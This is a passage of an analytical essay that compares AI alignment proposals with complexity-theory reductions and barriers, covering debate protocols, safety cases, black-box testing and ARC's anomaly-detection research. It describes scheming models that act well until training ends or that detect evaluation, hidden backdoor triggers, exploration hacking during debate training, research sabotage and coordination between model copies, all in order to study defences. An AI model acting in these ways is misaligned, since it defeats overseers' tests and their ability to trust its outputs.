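The sender doesn't know the key at the recipient's leaf, so she sends a chain of scrambled programs, one for each level. The recipient feeds in the fingerprints along the path. Each program unlocks the next, and the last one encrypts the message under the leaf's key, which the recipient can decrypt. These programs contain the instructions for multiplying in the group, whereas the separation treated multiplication as an oracle, which has no instructions to scramble.

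### Perfect knowledge of what people do

In alignment, the corresponding test applies to claims that solving one subproblem would be enough. If someone suggests that X is the core, a sceptic can assume a perfect solution to X and look at which difficulties remain. Assuming a better solution than anyone could build makes the test stronger, because a difficulty that remains with a perfect solution will also remain with an imperfect one. A formal separation would also need exact definitions of X and of alignment, and a proof that no method using X succeeds.

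In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano applies the test to the plan of inferring what people want from their behaviour and then having an AI pursue it. He assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. This table is an oracle in the technical sense. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

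Suppose the table shows that Ann loses her queen in nearly every game of chess. She might be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. If she says she wants to win, her answer is one more entry in the table, and it also fits an Ann who wants to lose without anyone noticing. Any behaviour fits the theory that the person wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. This theory predicts every entry correctly, but an AI that relied on it would help Ann lose her queen even if she wanted to win.

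More data can't settle the matter, because the table is already complete. We still need a model of Ann's mistakes. Christiano notes that researchers usually judge a model of behaviour by its accuracy, and that a perfectly accurate model of Ann would only let an AI imitate her. To do better than Ann, the AI needs a way to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Existing models of error are crude. Some assume, for instance, that people choose at random with a bias towards better options. Such models work well enough for narrow tasks like driving across town, but Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city.

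The chess example proves that behaviour alone doesn't determine values, but this limit applies only to methods that start from the table and assume nothing else. People understand one another by making assumptions about common mistakes, and an AI could perhaps do the same. Christiano concludes that the problem remains wide open, but he doesn't prove that it can't be solved. A stronger result would be hard to prove because "reasonable approximation" has no definition, and he thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was never well defined.

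The test also doesn't cover other plans. One reader suggested that when people's preferences are unclear, an AI could fall back on protecting their ability to act for themselves. That might require much less knowledge of what they want.

Christiano assumed a subproblem solved if ordinary progress in AI would probably solve it anyway. He expected that progress to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and he cared about "the residual", meaning whatever people would still need to know to control AI. The model of mistakes is therefore a kernel in the earlier sense, with ordinary progress as the preprocessing. He also argued that researchers who infer goals from behaviour should concentrate on modelling mistakes and on doing better than the people they learn from.

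### Unlimited computing power

Researchers at MIRI asked during the 2010s which parts of alignment they could not solve even with unlimited computing power. Chess, by contrast, is a problem that unlimited computing power would solve. In 1950 Claude Shannon noted that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. No real computer can do this, but the method is fully specified, so from then on the difficulty was making the computation feasible.

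Nobody has such a description for an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. The nearest candidate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But its reward is a signal, so it would do just as well by seizing whatever sends the signal as by making diamonds. To make it pursue diamonds rather than the signal, someone would have to specify which patterns inside an unknown program count as diamonds. This problem, called ontology identification, is one of the rival cores that Wentworth's trainees listed.

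Unlimited computing power resembles the first of Baker and colleagues' oracles, which is so strong that the difference between P and NP disappears. With no limit on computation, every problem that has an algorithm is easy. Any remaining difficulty must come from a missing definition, missing information or a question that no algorithm can answer. Assuming unlimited computing power is therefore a good test for finding conceptual gaps.

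Assuming a subproblem solved can also hide difficulties that exist only because computation is limited. In the comments on Barak (2025), *Call for suggestions*, where the computer scientist Boaz Barak asks what to teach in a course on AI safety, one commenter describes working on a theory of agents with no computational limits and concedes that it may miss the problems of self-trust that matter for alignment. A person struggles to check a more capable AI largely because they can't redo its reasoning, and unlimited computing power would remove that obstacle.

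The same commenter wonders whether the opposite project, a general theory of reasoning under limited computation, is "hard" or even "complete" for much of complexity theory. If so, it would be far too ambitious to finish before AI reaches human level. Complexity theorists would recognize this use of completeness as a reason to look for something easier, but the commenter offers no reduction. Barak replied that questions about how a weak agent can verify a strong one are close to his background in complexity theory, but that he planned to keep the course very empirical.

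The diamond example also falls short of a separation because it is a single instance. Complexity theorists prove hardness for infinite families of instances, since for any single instance some program already has the right answer built in. Similarly, if a program that safely makes diamonds is possible, it exists as a string of symbols, and the difficulty is in knowing which string. MIRI's question highlights this difficulty but gives no measure of how great it is.

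### Perfect interpretability

The third argument assumes that people completely understand what goes on inside an AI. In *Just Retarget the Search* (2022), John Wentworth argues that this would make the rest fairly easy. As *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* describes his proposal, people would find the concept of human values inside the machine and make it the target of the machine's optimization. The proposal therefore reduces alignment to interpretability, whereas the first two arguments were attempts to find a gap.

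Besides the ability to read and edit an AI, the plan requires the AI to contain a search process with a target that people can replace. If the AI is instead a large collection of habits, even a perfect tool would reveal no target to change. The AI must also have a concept of human values, and people must distinguish that concept from similar ones, such as "what people say they value" or "what earned approval in training". These are extra assumptions, comparable to the one-way functions that Sahai and Waters needed in addition to iO.

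The reduction also needs a limit on editing. Without one, people could "edit" an AI by deleting it and writing an aligned AI in its place. Interpretability would then suffice for alignment only because the last step assumes that alignment is already solved, which Mount's rule forbids.

In *The hard core of alignment*, Cole Wyeth compares Wentworth's plan to activation steering, an existing technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding chosen patterns to its internal activity. He sees both as ways to give a machine richer feedback than a reward. He worries that a capable system would make itself unreadable. Assuming perfect interpretability removes that problem, but a real tool might fail on exactly the systems people most need to understand.

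A capable system that people understood completely but could not align with any modest edit would formally refute the plan. Nobody has built such a system, but nobody has confirmed the plan's assumptions for the most capable systems either, so for now the plan is useful as a list of properties that researchers can look for in trained networks.

### Testing a model only by its behaviour

The counting step in Baker and colleagues' proof applies directly to the alignment question of whether tests can show that a model never misbehaves. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs is like an algorithm querying an oracle.

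Any fixed testing procedure, including one that chooses each test based on earlier answers, tries a particular set of inputs when run on a model that always behaves well. A second model could behave identically except on one input outside that set. Both models would give the same answers to every test, so the procedure has to pass both or fail both.

Choosing tests at random helps very little. Suppose the bad input is a single random 100-bit string, about a dozen characters of text. A tester who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 1 in 2,900 of the possible strings. This limit doesn't depend on whether P = NP or on how clever the tester is.

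The argument is about whether any bad input exists. Random tests can still show that bad inputs are rare, as in the earlier example with five billion tests, and rarity is enough when isolated failures do little harm.

It also assumes that the model's answer to one input reveals nothing about its answers to others. The oracle has this property because Baker and colleagues could place each secret string wherever they liked. A trained network usually treats similar inputs similarly, so a tester who finds slightly odd behaviour can try similar inputs. How much this helps with a deliberately hidden trigger depends on how real networks behave, which the counting step does not address.

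Misbehaviour can also be common and still escape testing. In the discussion of his course, Barak asks why models might be able to distinguish evaluation from deployment and act differently in each. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies an input as real use. Such inputs might make up half of everything it receives, but a tester whose inputs all look like tests would never send one. Detecting the misbehaviour would require more realistic tests rather than more of the same kind.

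If people can efficiently recognize a harmful output, then finding an input that produces one is an NP search problem, because a bad input is easy to check. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find such an input by reading the model's code, while someone limited to queries would still face 2ⁿ possible inputs. The proof that behavioural tests can't find every trigger is therefore a reason to study a model's internals, though it doesn't show that doing so will succeed. The backdoor theorem of Christiano and colleagues shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trigger in some programs stays hidden even from a defender who reads all the code.

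### Barriers and indirect problems

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described another barrier in complexity theory. They considered a broad class of arguments about circuits, which they called natural proofs, and showed that any such argument strong enough to prove P ≠ NP would also break widely used cryptography.

One commenter on Barak's post proposed that a course on AI safety should teach barriers of this sort, but granted that they would be much less crisp than in mathematics. Each would describe a set of approaches that probably can't work. For example, if people get only one chance to build a safe superhuman AI, no solution can depend on first observing how such an AI behaves. Another barrier is that no solution can require an AI much smarter than people to think only in ways people already understand.

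Restating a worry this way makes it easier to apply, because a researcher can check whether a given plan belongs to the excluded set. Soares uses the sharp left turn in the same way to examine other people's research. But the first barrier depends on the premise that an early failure would be irreversible. Baker and colleagues didn't need such a premise, because they built an explicit world in which each excluded proof would give a false result.

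Another commenter urged Barak to cover the "Hard Part of Alignment" itself. The reply compared this to P versus NP. Many complexity theorists would like to solve that problem, the reply said, but they don't tell one another to work on the hard part, and announcing that one is trying to solve it is considered "slightly cringe". Direct approaches fail, in many cases provably, so researchers work on related questions that they expect someone will have to answer first, such as algebraic complexity or lower bounds on circuit size. The reply suggested that alignment is similar, in that many people have tried to write down a solution, failed, and moved to problems that they hope bear on the hard part.

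Fortnow's history supports the first half of this comparison. He writes that circuit complexity developed as a possible way to attack problems like P versus NP, partly because oracle results had made other methods look hopeless. Barriers also helped researchers find new techniques. When someone proved a theorem that fails relative to some oracle, researchers could search the proof for the step that didn't relativize and try that step elsewhere.

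Fortnow also recommends trying to prove a statement while trying to build an oracle against it. Shafi Goldwasser and Sipser set out to build an oracle relative to which interactive proofs gain power when the verifier hides its random choices from the prover. Their failure led them to a proof that hiding the choices makes no essential difference. An alignment researcher could similarly alternate between improving a plan and constructing a system on which it fails.

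The comparison is weaker on the alignment side. Complexity theorists turned away from direct attacks because of theorems, whereas alignment researchers have mostly been discouraged by their own failed attempts, which may only show that nobody has had the right idea yet. The person who answered the reply largely agreed with it, but guessed that alignment would be easier than P versus NP and complained that no good resource clearly explains what the hard part is. Complexity theorists have had an exact statement of their problem since 1971, so they can tell when an indirect result bears on it. For example, they know that the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a result in algebraic complexity, leave P versus NP open.

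## AI debate as a reduction to human judgement

Debate comes closer to a real reduction than any other alignment proposal, because theorists have proved exactly what a judge can decide with its help and what resources that takes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a person decides which of them is right, and training rewards the winner. People can often follow an argument about a question they couldn't have answered alone, so debate might let them train AIs on tasks beyond their own abilities.

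*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a company's software. A second AI reviews the code and claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to an outside library. The dispute then depends on which version of that library the company runs, which a person can check quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

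### Checking one step of a long computation

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, an efficient judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. As in the proof of Shamir's theorem, they only needed to handle quantified Boolean formulas. The debater who says that the formula is true chooses a value for each "there is", and its opponent chooses one for each "for every". The judge then checks whether these values satisfy the formula, and whichever debater is right about the formula can always win.

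Perfect play is unrealistic because choosing the right values can be as hard as solving the whole problem, and no real AI can solve PSPACE-complete problems in general. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replaced the perfect players with efficient ones in a scheme called doubly-efficient debate. They also modelled human judgement as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions but whose inner workings are hidden.

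*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the scheme with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a procedure in plain English: find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement. If the search finds 400 studies, the procedure makes at least 400 queries to the oracle, far too many for experts to answer each time an AI needs feedback.

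Debate cuts this to one question. Call the two AIs the writer and the critic.

1. The writer carries out the procedure and writes down every step, predicting the human answer wherever the procedure needs one.
2. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking the human oracle at most one question. If the step is right, the writer wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

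If every step is right, the critic has no error to point to. If the writer's conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the critic can find it by carrying out the procedure itself and comparing the results. An expert then reads one study instead of 400.

For a procedure with T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of computation, however much its opponent uses. The number of questions to the human oracle stays constant as T grows. That number doesn't include the debaters' predictions of human answers, so the scheme assumes that both AIs can predict what an expert would say. Since experts disagree, a more elaborate version has the writer predict the probability of each answer. If the critic disputes a probability, the judge asks the oracle the same question several times and compares the answers with the prediction.

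*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The critic's pointer to the disputed gate takes log₂ s bits, and the other three are the writer's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. So 43 bits are enough for a circuit with about a trillion gates. More generally, if the input has n bits, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide everything that efficient debates can decide. The count doesn't measure how hard it is to judge, since one bit might record an expert's verdict on a study that took a week to assess.

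Written as a reduction, the result is "supervising a long computation ≤ judging one step of it". It has most of what made NP-completeness a theorem: an explicit translation, a bound on the resources required, and a class whose definition doesn't mention debate (computations that people can break into steps they can judge).

In Cook's reductions, the machine itself translates the problem and only the oracle has to be trusted, whereas in debate two untrusted AIs do nearly all the work of the reduction. The result is reliable only if the AIs compete and the honest one argues well. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

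The theorem also guarantees only that the judge ends up with the answer the full procedure would have given if people had answered all 400 questions. This is weaker than alignment, because if experts would have misjudged many of the studies, debate reproduces their mistakes.

### Why the proofs must relativize

Shamir's theorem covers all of PSPACE with a single untrusted prover and no critic, but its proof doesn't carry over to the caffeine procedure because it depends on turning the problem into a polynomial. The procedure relies on an expert to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, and there is no formula for that judgement. The proof would also need to know what the expert would say if an answer of "yes" were replaced by a number such as 5, which nobody can ask.

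This is why proofs about debate have to relativize. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because for almost every random oracle, PSPACE contains problems that a single prover can't prove to an efficient verifier. The game with quantified formulas does relativize, because the judge only evaluates the formula at true-or-false values and can ask the oracle any questions the formula includes. The game uses competition between two provers in place of the algebra in the proof of IP = PSPACE.

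The same trade appears one level higher, with NEXP, which resembles NP except that the proofs can be exponentially long and can take exponential time to check.

| Class of problems | If the verifier can use algebra | If part of the computation is an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers that can't talk to each other | Two competing provers, each able to question fresh copies of the other |

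Questioning fresh copies of a debater is called cross-examination. Each copy's answers must be consistent with those of earlier copies, which it can't see, so the debater has to settle on one enormous proof without writing it down.

Relativization is only a rule of thumb here, because people aren't oracles. A neural network trained to imitate a judge has a circuit, and algebraic methods could in principle prove statements about that circuit, but someone would still have to show that the network judges as the person would. *How to Avoid Debate* tries to do without the second AI by developing single-prover proofs for computations that consult an oracle, such as human judgement or the web. This is compatible with the barrier, which stops a single prover from reaching all of PSPACE but leaves narrower classes open.

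### Obfuscated arguments

In doubly-efficient debate, one debater has to write out the whole computation in steps that people can judge. This could take far too many steps to be practical. An AI might reach an answer in 1,000 steps using patterns it learned from its entire training data, and each of those steps might take another 1,000 to explain to a person, for a total of a million.

Recursive debate is meant to avoid this. The writer lists its own 1,000 steps, the critic disputes one, and the writer expands only that one into 1,000 simpler steps. The writer has then produced 2,000 steps instead of a million. With ten levels, it would produce 10,000 steps instead of 10³⁰.

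Experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI revealed the problem with recursion. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that human debaters argued over the answers to physics problems before a judge who lacked the background to work them out. Barnes found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop all but one. A dishonest debater could still give a long, plausible argument containing a fatal mistake that neither debater could find. *Debate update*, the 2020 report on the experiments, called these "obfuscated arguments" and offered no fix.

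Factoring gives a clear example. A computer can tell that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. Suppose the writer claims that 91 is prime. The writer splits the numbers from 2 to 90 into nine intervals (2 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on) and claims that each one contains no factor of 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the claims about the first two intervals are false and the other seven are true.

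Anyone can find the mistake in this case. But suppose the number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The remainder test still shows at once that it isn't prime, so both debaters know that the writer's argument is wrong. At most two of the claims about intervals are false, and no known efficient method finds either of them. If there are 1,000 intervals, a critic that picks one at random has at most a 1 in 500 chance of picking a false claim. The writer then splits that interval into 1,000 smaller ones, and the critic has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that the critic's chosen interval still contains a factor is about 2 in a billion.

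The critic tells the judge that the writer's argument must contain a mistake, but cannot say where. If the judge sides with the writer, obfuscation is a winning strategy. But if the judge rejects every argument whose mistakes would be hard to find, honest arguments of that kind lose too.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one possible solution. The critic picks two primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of the writer which intervals contain the factors. The critic knows the answer, so it can catch a copy that claims to know and gets it wrong. This exposes the writer's bluff only if the copy can't distinguish the planted question from a real one. The method fails for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, because nobody can efficiently make up a question together with its answer. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The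 response was to concede that this would count against the writer only if the planted and real questions were known to be equally hard, and that nobody had a useful way to formalize equal hardness.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, changes who has to find the mistake.

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
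2. The estimator says how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it correctly said whether the estimate was too high or too low. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimate and the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the probability the estimator gave a claim and the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator's first estimate agrees with the prover's answer.

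In the factoring example, the remainder test shows that the number isn't prime, but the estimator can't locate the factors. It can estimate that exactly two of the 1,000 intervals contain a factor and that every pair is equally likely. Each of the prover's claims then has an estimated 99.8 per cent chance of being true, but there is no chance that all of them are true, which is consistent with the test. The prover must now name an interval where the estimate is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factors either. Whichever interval it picks almost certainly contains no factor, so the estimate is off by only 0.2 percentage points and the prover earns almost nothing.

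Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for dishonest arguments in general. For any fixed prover strategy, they start with an estimator that guesses uniformly and look for a test, built from the prover's own abilities, that can tell the estimates from the true answers. If they find one, they adjust the estimates to pass it and look for another. This must end after a limited number of adjustments, and the prover then can't reliably exploit the estimator's errors.

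Each adjustment in that proof uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no way to build it. Impagliazzo's proof of the hard-core lemma has the same drawback. The estimator is supposed to need only somewhat more computation than the prover, but the bound on its size includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 134 million for nine.

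### What stability rules out

An honest prover must also be able to win. For this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need to assume stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the verdict on the main claim only slightly.

Suppose a true claim rests on nine true subclaims, and a dishonest estimator wants to give the claim only a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the argument needs all nine, the estimator can say there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 94.4 per cent chance of being true, so the estimator is off by only 5.6 percentage points on each. If any five of the nine would be enough, the estimator has to say there is a 50 per cent chance that at least five are false, so it is off by at least 27.8 points on some subclaim.

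The gap widens with depth. If every subclaim rests on nine more in the same way, an estimator's error that starts at 50 percentage points can shrink to 0.00085 points after five rounds in the all-nine argument, but it is still about 2.6 points in the five-of-nine argument.

The prover's reward depends on that error, so distinguishing honest from dishonest play during training would take on the order of 59,000 debates for the all-nine argument and about 19 for the five-of-nine argument.

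The estimator cannot distinguish the case where all the subclaims in the all-nine argument are true from the case where one is false, so the protocol rejects the argument in both cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. An honest prover must find at least one stable argument for its claim, made of subclaims that the prover itself can answer correctly.

The definition of stability has changed since 2025. The original version required an error in a claim to be smaller than the errors in its subclaims, and a theorem showed that enough independent evidence would achieve this. Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), therefore named independence as a key open problem. One question is whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent.

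Three new co-authors then found an error in the main theorem, and the paper's July 2026 revision corrects it. The original definition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given its answers on the earlier ones. The new definition limits only the error in each subclaim's overall probability, so the estimator may predict that all nine subclaims fail together. Stability limits how fast errors can then grow from one level to the next. The revision no longer contains the theorem about independent evidence, and it lists as an open question which kinds of problem have stable arguments. Independence still matters in practice, because five studies that share one faulty dataset support a conclusion no better than a single study does.

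Commenting on the 2025 summary, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's estimate of how serious obfuscated arguments are. In her view, a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the problem was to accept the good ones among them. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. She also noted that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 definition relaxes this by allowing errors to grow, but this helps little with a long chain of reasoning, as the figure of 59,000 debates shows. Irving agreed with her at the time, and in June 2026 he still said that nobody had a good solution.

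Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because most of what an AI has learned has a short, stable justification. Or someone might design a protocol for recognizing when the debaters could find a mistake if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell whether they would be able to find a mistake in a long proof, because they understand the subject well enough to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is plausible. Proofs may also need debate less than other arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims to the proof assistant Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

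### Choosing subproblems with a safety case

Even a perfect debate protocol would only be part of a plan. UK AISI works out the other parts by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence, and treats any claim that still lacks evidence as a research problem.

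*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI that carries out AI research in an offline datacentre. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't has four key claims.

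| Key claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible | A guarantee that the AI isn't avoiding strategies that would win |
| An AI that plays the game well gives wrong answers only rarely | Stable arguments, and human judges without systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low after deployment | A method for settings where the company can't rely on continued training |
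| The setting can tolerate that error rate | Evidence about how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If they were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument would have only a 66 per cent chance. Prover-estimator debate handles all-or-nothing arguments like this one badly. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with separate evidence, such as tests of the AI's behaviour or studies of its internals, so that safety doesn't depend on this argument alone.

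This list of subproblems has no core. Solving obfuscated arguments would support part of the claim that good play means few wrong answers, but would not support the other three claims. Each item is necessary for this argument but may not be necessary for alignment, since someone who aligned an AI by another method might never need stable arguments or a theory of debate.

The argument is weakest at the first gap on the list, which Buhl and colleagues call a major one. An AI could engage in exploration hacking, deliberately not trying some strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debater might, for instance, never use a strong counterargument that it would rather people didn't learn. Training would then converge without reaching the honest equilibrium that the theorems describe. One proposed check is to have a trusted model attempt the same debate many times and see whether its best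 attempt gets more reward than the AI usually does. Nobody yet knows how to turn such checks into a guarantee.

Buhl and colleagues also expect good human input to be among the hardest parts. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. A debater could also use a word such as "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one branch of an argument and "harmless" in another. A judge who sees only the end of one branch would miss the switch. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Buhl and colleagues hope that someone can combine the two methods.

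The fourth claim requires more than a low average error rate, because an AI that could choose where to make its errors might concentrate them in a single run. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre to keep runs from coordinating, but note that copies of the same model might coordinate anyway.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" concludes that its argument is not strong with current techniques. So far, the sketch has been useful for directing research, as it became the basis of the alignment section of UK AISI's research agenda. Formal work clearly changed what the agenda covers, though the safety case influenced the choice of problems as much as complexity theory did.

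*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it was used to plan research years before anyone could complete the safety case. But it starts from a chosen technique and works through only one of the three hazards it names, leaving malicious code and escape from the datacentre for later. Its list of subproblems is therefore probably too short.

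In 2026 Irving and several UK AISI researchers helped found Resolution, a non-profit that chooses its problems differently. It is pursuing debate alongside learning theory, game theory and other approaches. Any of these might fail, but Resolution hopes that success in any one would increase confidence in alignment. If five independent approaches each had a 20 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. A single success would still leave gaps in a safety case like the one above, but Resolution hopes that partial results in one area can fill gaps in another.

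One such gap is whether training can reach debate's safe equilibria. If it can't, the theorems about those equilibria are of no use. There is little experimental evidence on this yet. Debate has helped judges reach more accurate answers when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but according to Buhl and colleagues, this had not carried over to settings where the judge knew about as much as the debaters. Irving says that current models' arguments lose accuracy and fall apart after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours.

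## The Alignment Research Center's chain of subproblems

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, has made the most developed attempt to trace alignment back to one mathematical question. ARC starts from the aim of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, divides that aim into subproblems, and divides those again. The most basic subproblem is how to explain what a neural network computes, in a form that a program can use. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) presents the chain as a diagram with arrows from each subproblem to the one it serves.

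According to a footnote, an arrow means that solving one problem "should help solve another", which is weaker than the reduction it resembles. In some places researchers would have to solve every subproblem, and in others any one would be enough.

### Honest reports and unfamiliar inputs

One of the two subproblems at the top is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), training an AI to report what it believes rather than what a person would think is true. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and an AI that predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief is going to take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that they still show it, the AI will correctly predict an image of the diamond. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but its prediction doesn't reveal it.

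Asking the AI whether the diamond is safe and training it on the right answers may not help. Suppose people can correctly label whether the diamond was safe on each of 10,000 nights. An AI that reports its own beliefs gets all of them right, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would say. The two differ only on nights when the cameras fool people, and people can't label those nights correctly.

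The other subproblem, alignment robustness, is to keep an AI aligned on inputs unlike those in its training. The standard example of failure is a scheming AI that behaves well until it sees signs that training is over.

A solution to ELK would let people check whether an AI believes its own actions are helpful, and could inform the rewards used in training. The argument for this first link is informal and incomplete. For example, an honest answer protects people only if they ask the right question before the AI acts.

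*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has since organized its work around more concrete questions.

### Telling mechanisms apart

ARC hopes to make progress on both subproblems with heuristic explanations, which are formal but unproven accounts of why a computation behaves as it does. Mathematicians often use informal ones, for example to estimate how common twin primes are. About one in 14 whole numbers near a million is prime. If p and p + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 190 would start a pair of twin primes. The true figure is closer to one in 145, partly because p and p + 2 are either both odd or both even. Accounting for this and similar patterns makes the estimate very accurate, even without a proof.

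ARC wants a formal language for such arguments about neural networks. An explanation would not need to be smaller than the network or easier for people to read, because a program would use it.

One use is mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would first explain why the cameras show a diamond on nights when nobody tampers with them. Later, a program would check whether the AI's internal activity fits that explanation. The program would raise an alarm if the cameras still showed a diamond but for a different reason.

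In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this plan into three steps: formalizing explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular case happens because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and considered the second the main technical risk. But the third step, anomaly detection, has proved very hard even to state, and work on it is mostly on hold. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't "begin to articulate" how it would work.

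Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same reason. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. Nothing like this happened in training, so a detector might raise an alarm even though the AI did its job. Conversely, a detector might miss a scheming AI's betrayal, because an AI that always acts to gain power has the same reason for behaving well in training and for betraying us later.

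Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found some that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. ARC treats its theorems on backdoor defence, which assume a random trigger, as a rough analogy for this link.

### Estimating rare failures

The second use of explanations is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. Developers with time for 10,000 test runs can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion by sampling, since they will probably see no failures in either case.

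Searching for a bad input can also fail. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled version that looks random, begins with 40 zero bits. Finding such an input takes about a trillion tries. But someone who reads the model's code and treats the hash as random can estimate the failure rate at one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, without finding a bad input.

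Developers could then search for types of input on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high and adjust the model to lower it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) identifies two main gaps in this sketch of a training method. Developers need a program that recognizes catastrophes, and a smarter model might fool that program. They also need an efficient way to estimate the probabilities.

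Even a good estimate may be too small to train against. A model might behave well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Those factors have a negligible chance of appearing in ordinary inputs, so training would barely affect the model's plan to misbehave when it sees them. ARC would like to handle distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "pairs of primes whose product is RSA-2048", which describes the dangerous input without anyone having to know the factors.

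In *Low probability estimation in language models* (2024), ARC tested several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. The method inspired by heuristic explanations beat plain random sampling but not methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

| Link in the chain | Its status |
|---|---|
| ELK and alignment robustness help solve alignment | Informal argument |
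| Telling mechanisms apart helps with ELK | Hope |
| Telling mechanisms apart helps with alignment robustness | Hope, with theorems about backdoors as an analogy |
| Estimating rare failures helps with alignment robustness | Sketch of a training method |
| Heuristic explanations help tell mechanisms apart | Partly formal sketch, but no well-defined conjecture |
| Heuristic explanations help estimate rare failures | Partly formal sketch, with working algorithms for some random networks |

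### The no-coincidence conjecture

Everything above depends on explanations existing. ARC expects them to exist because of a principle the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

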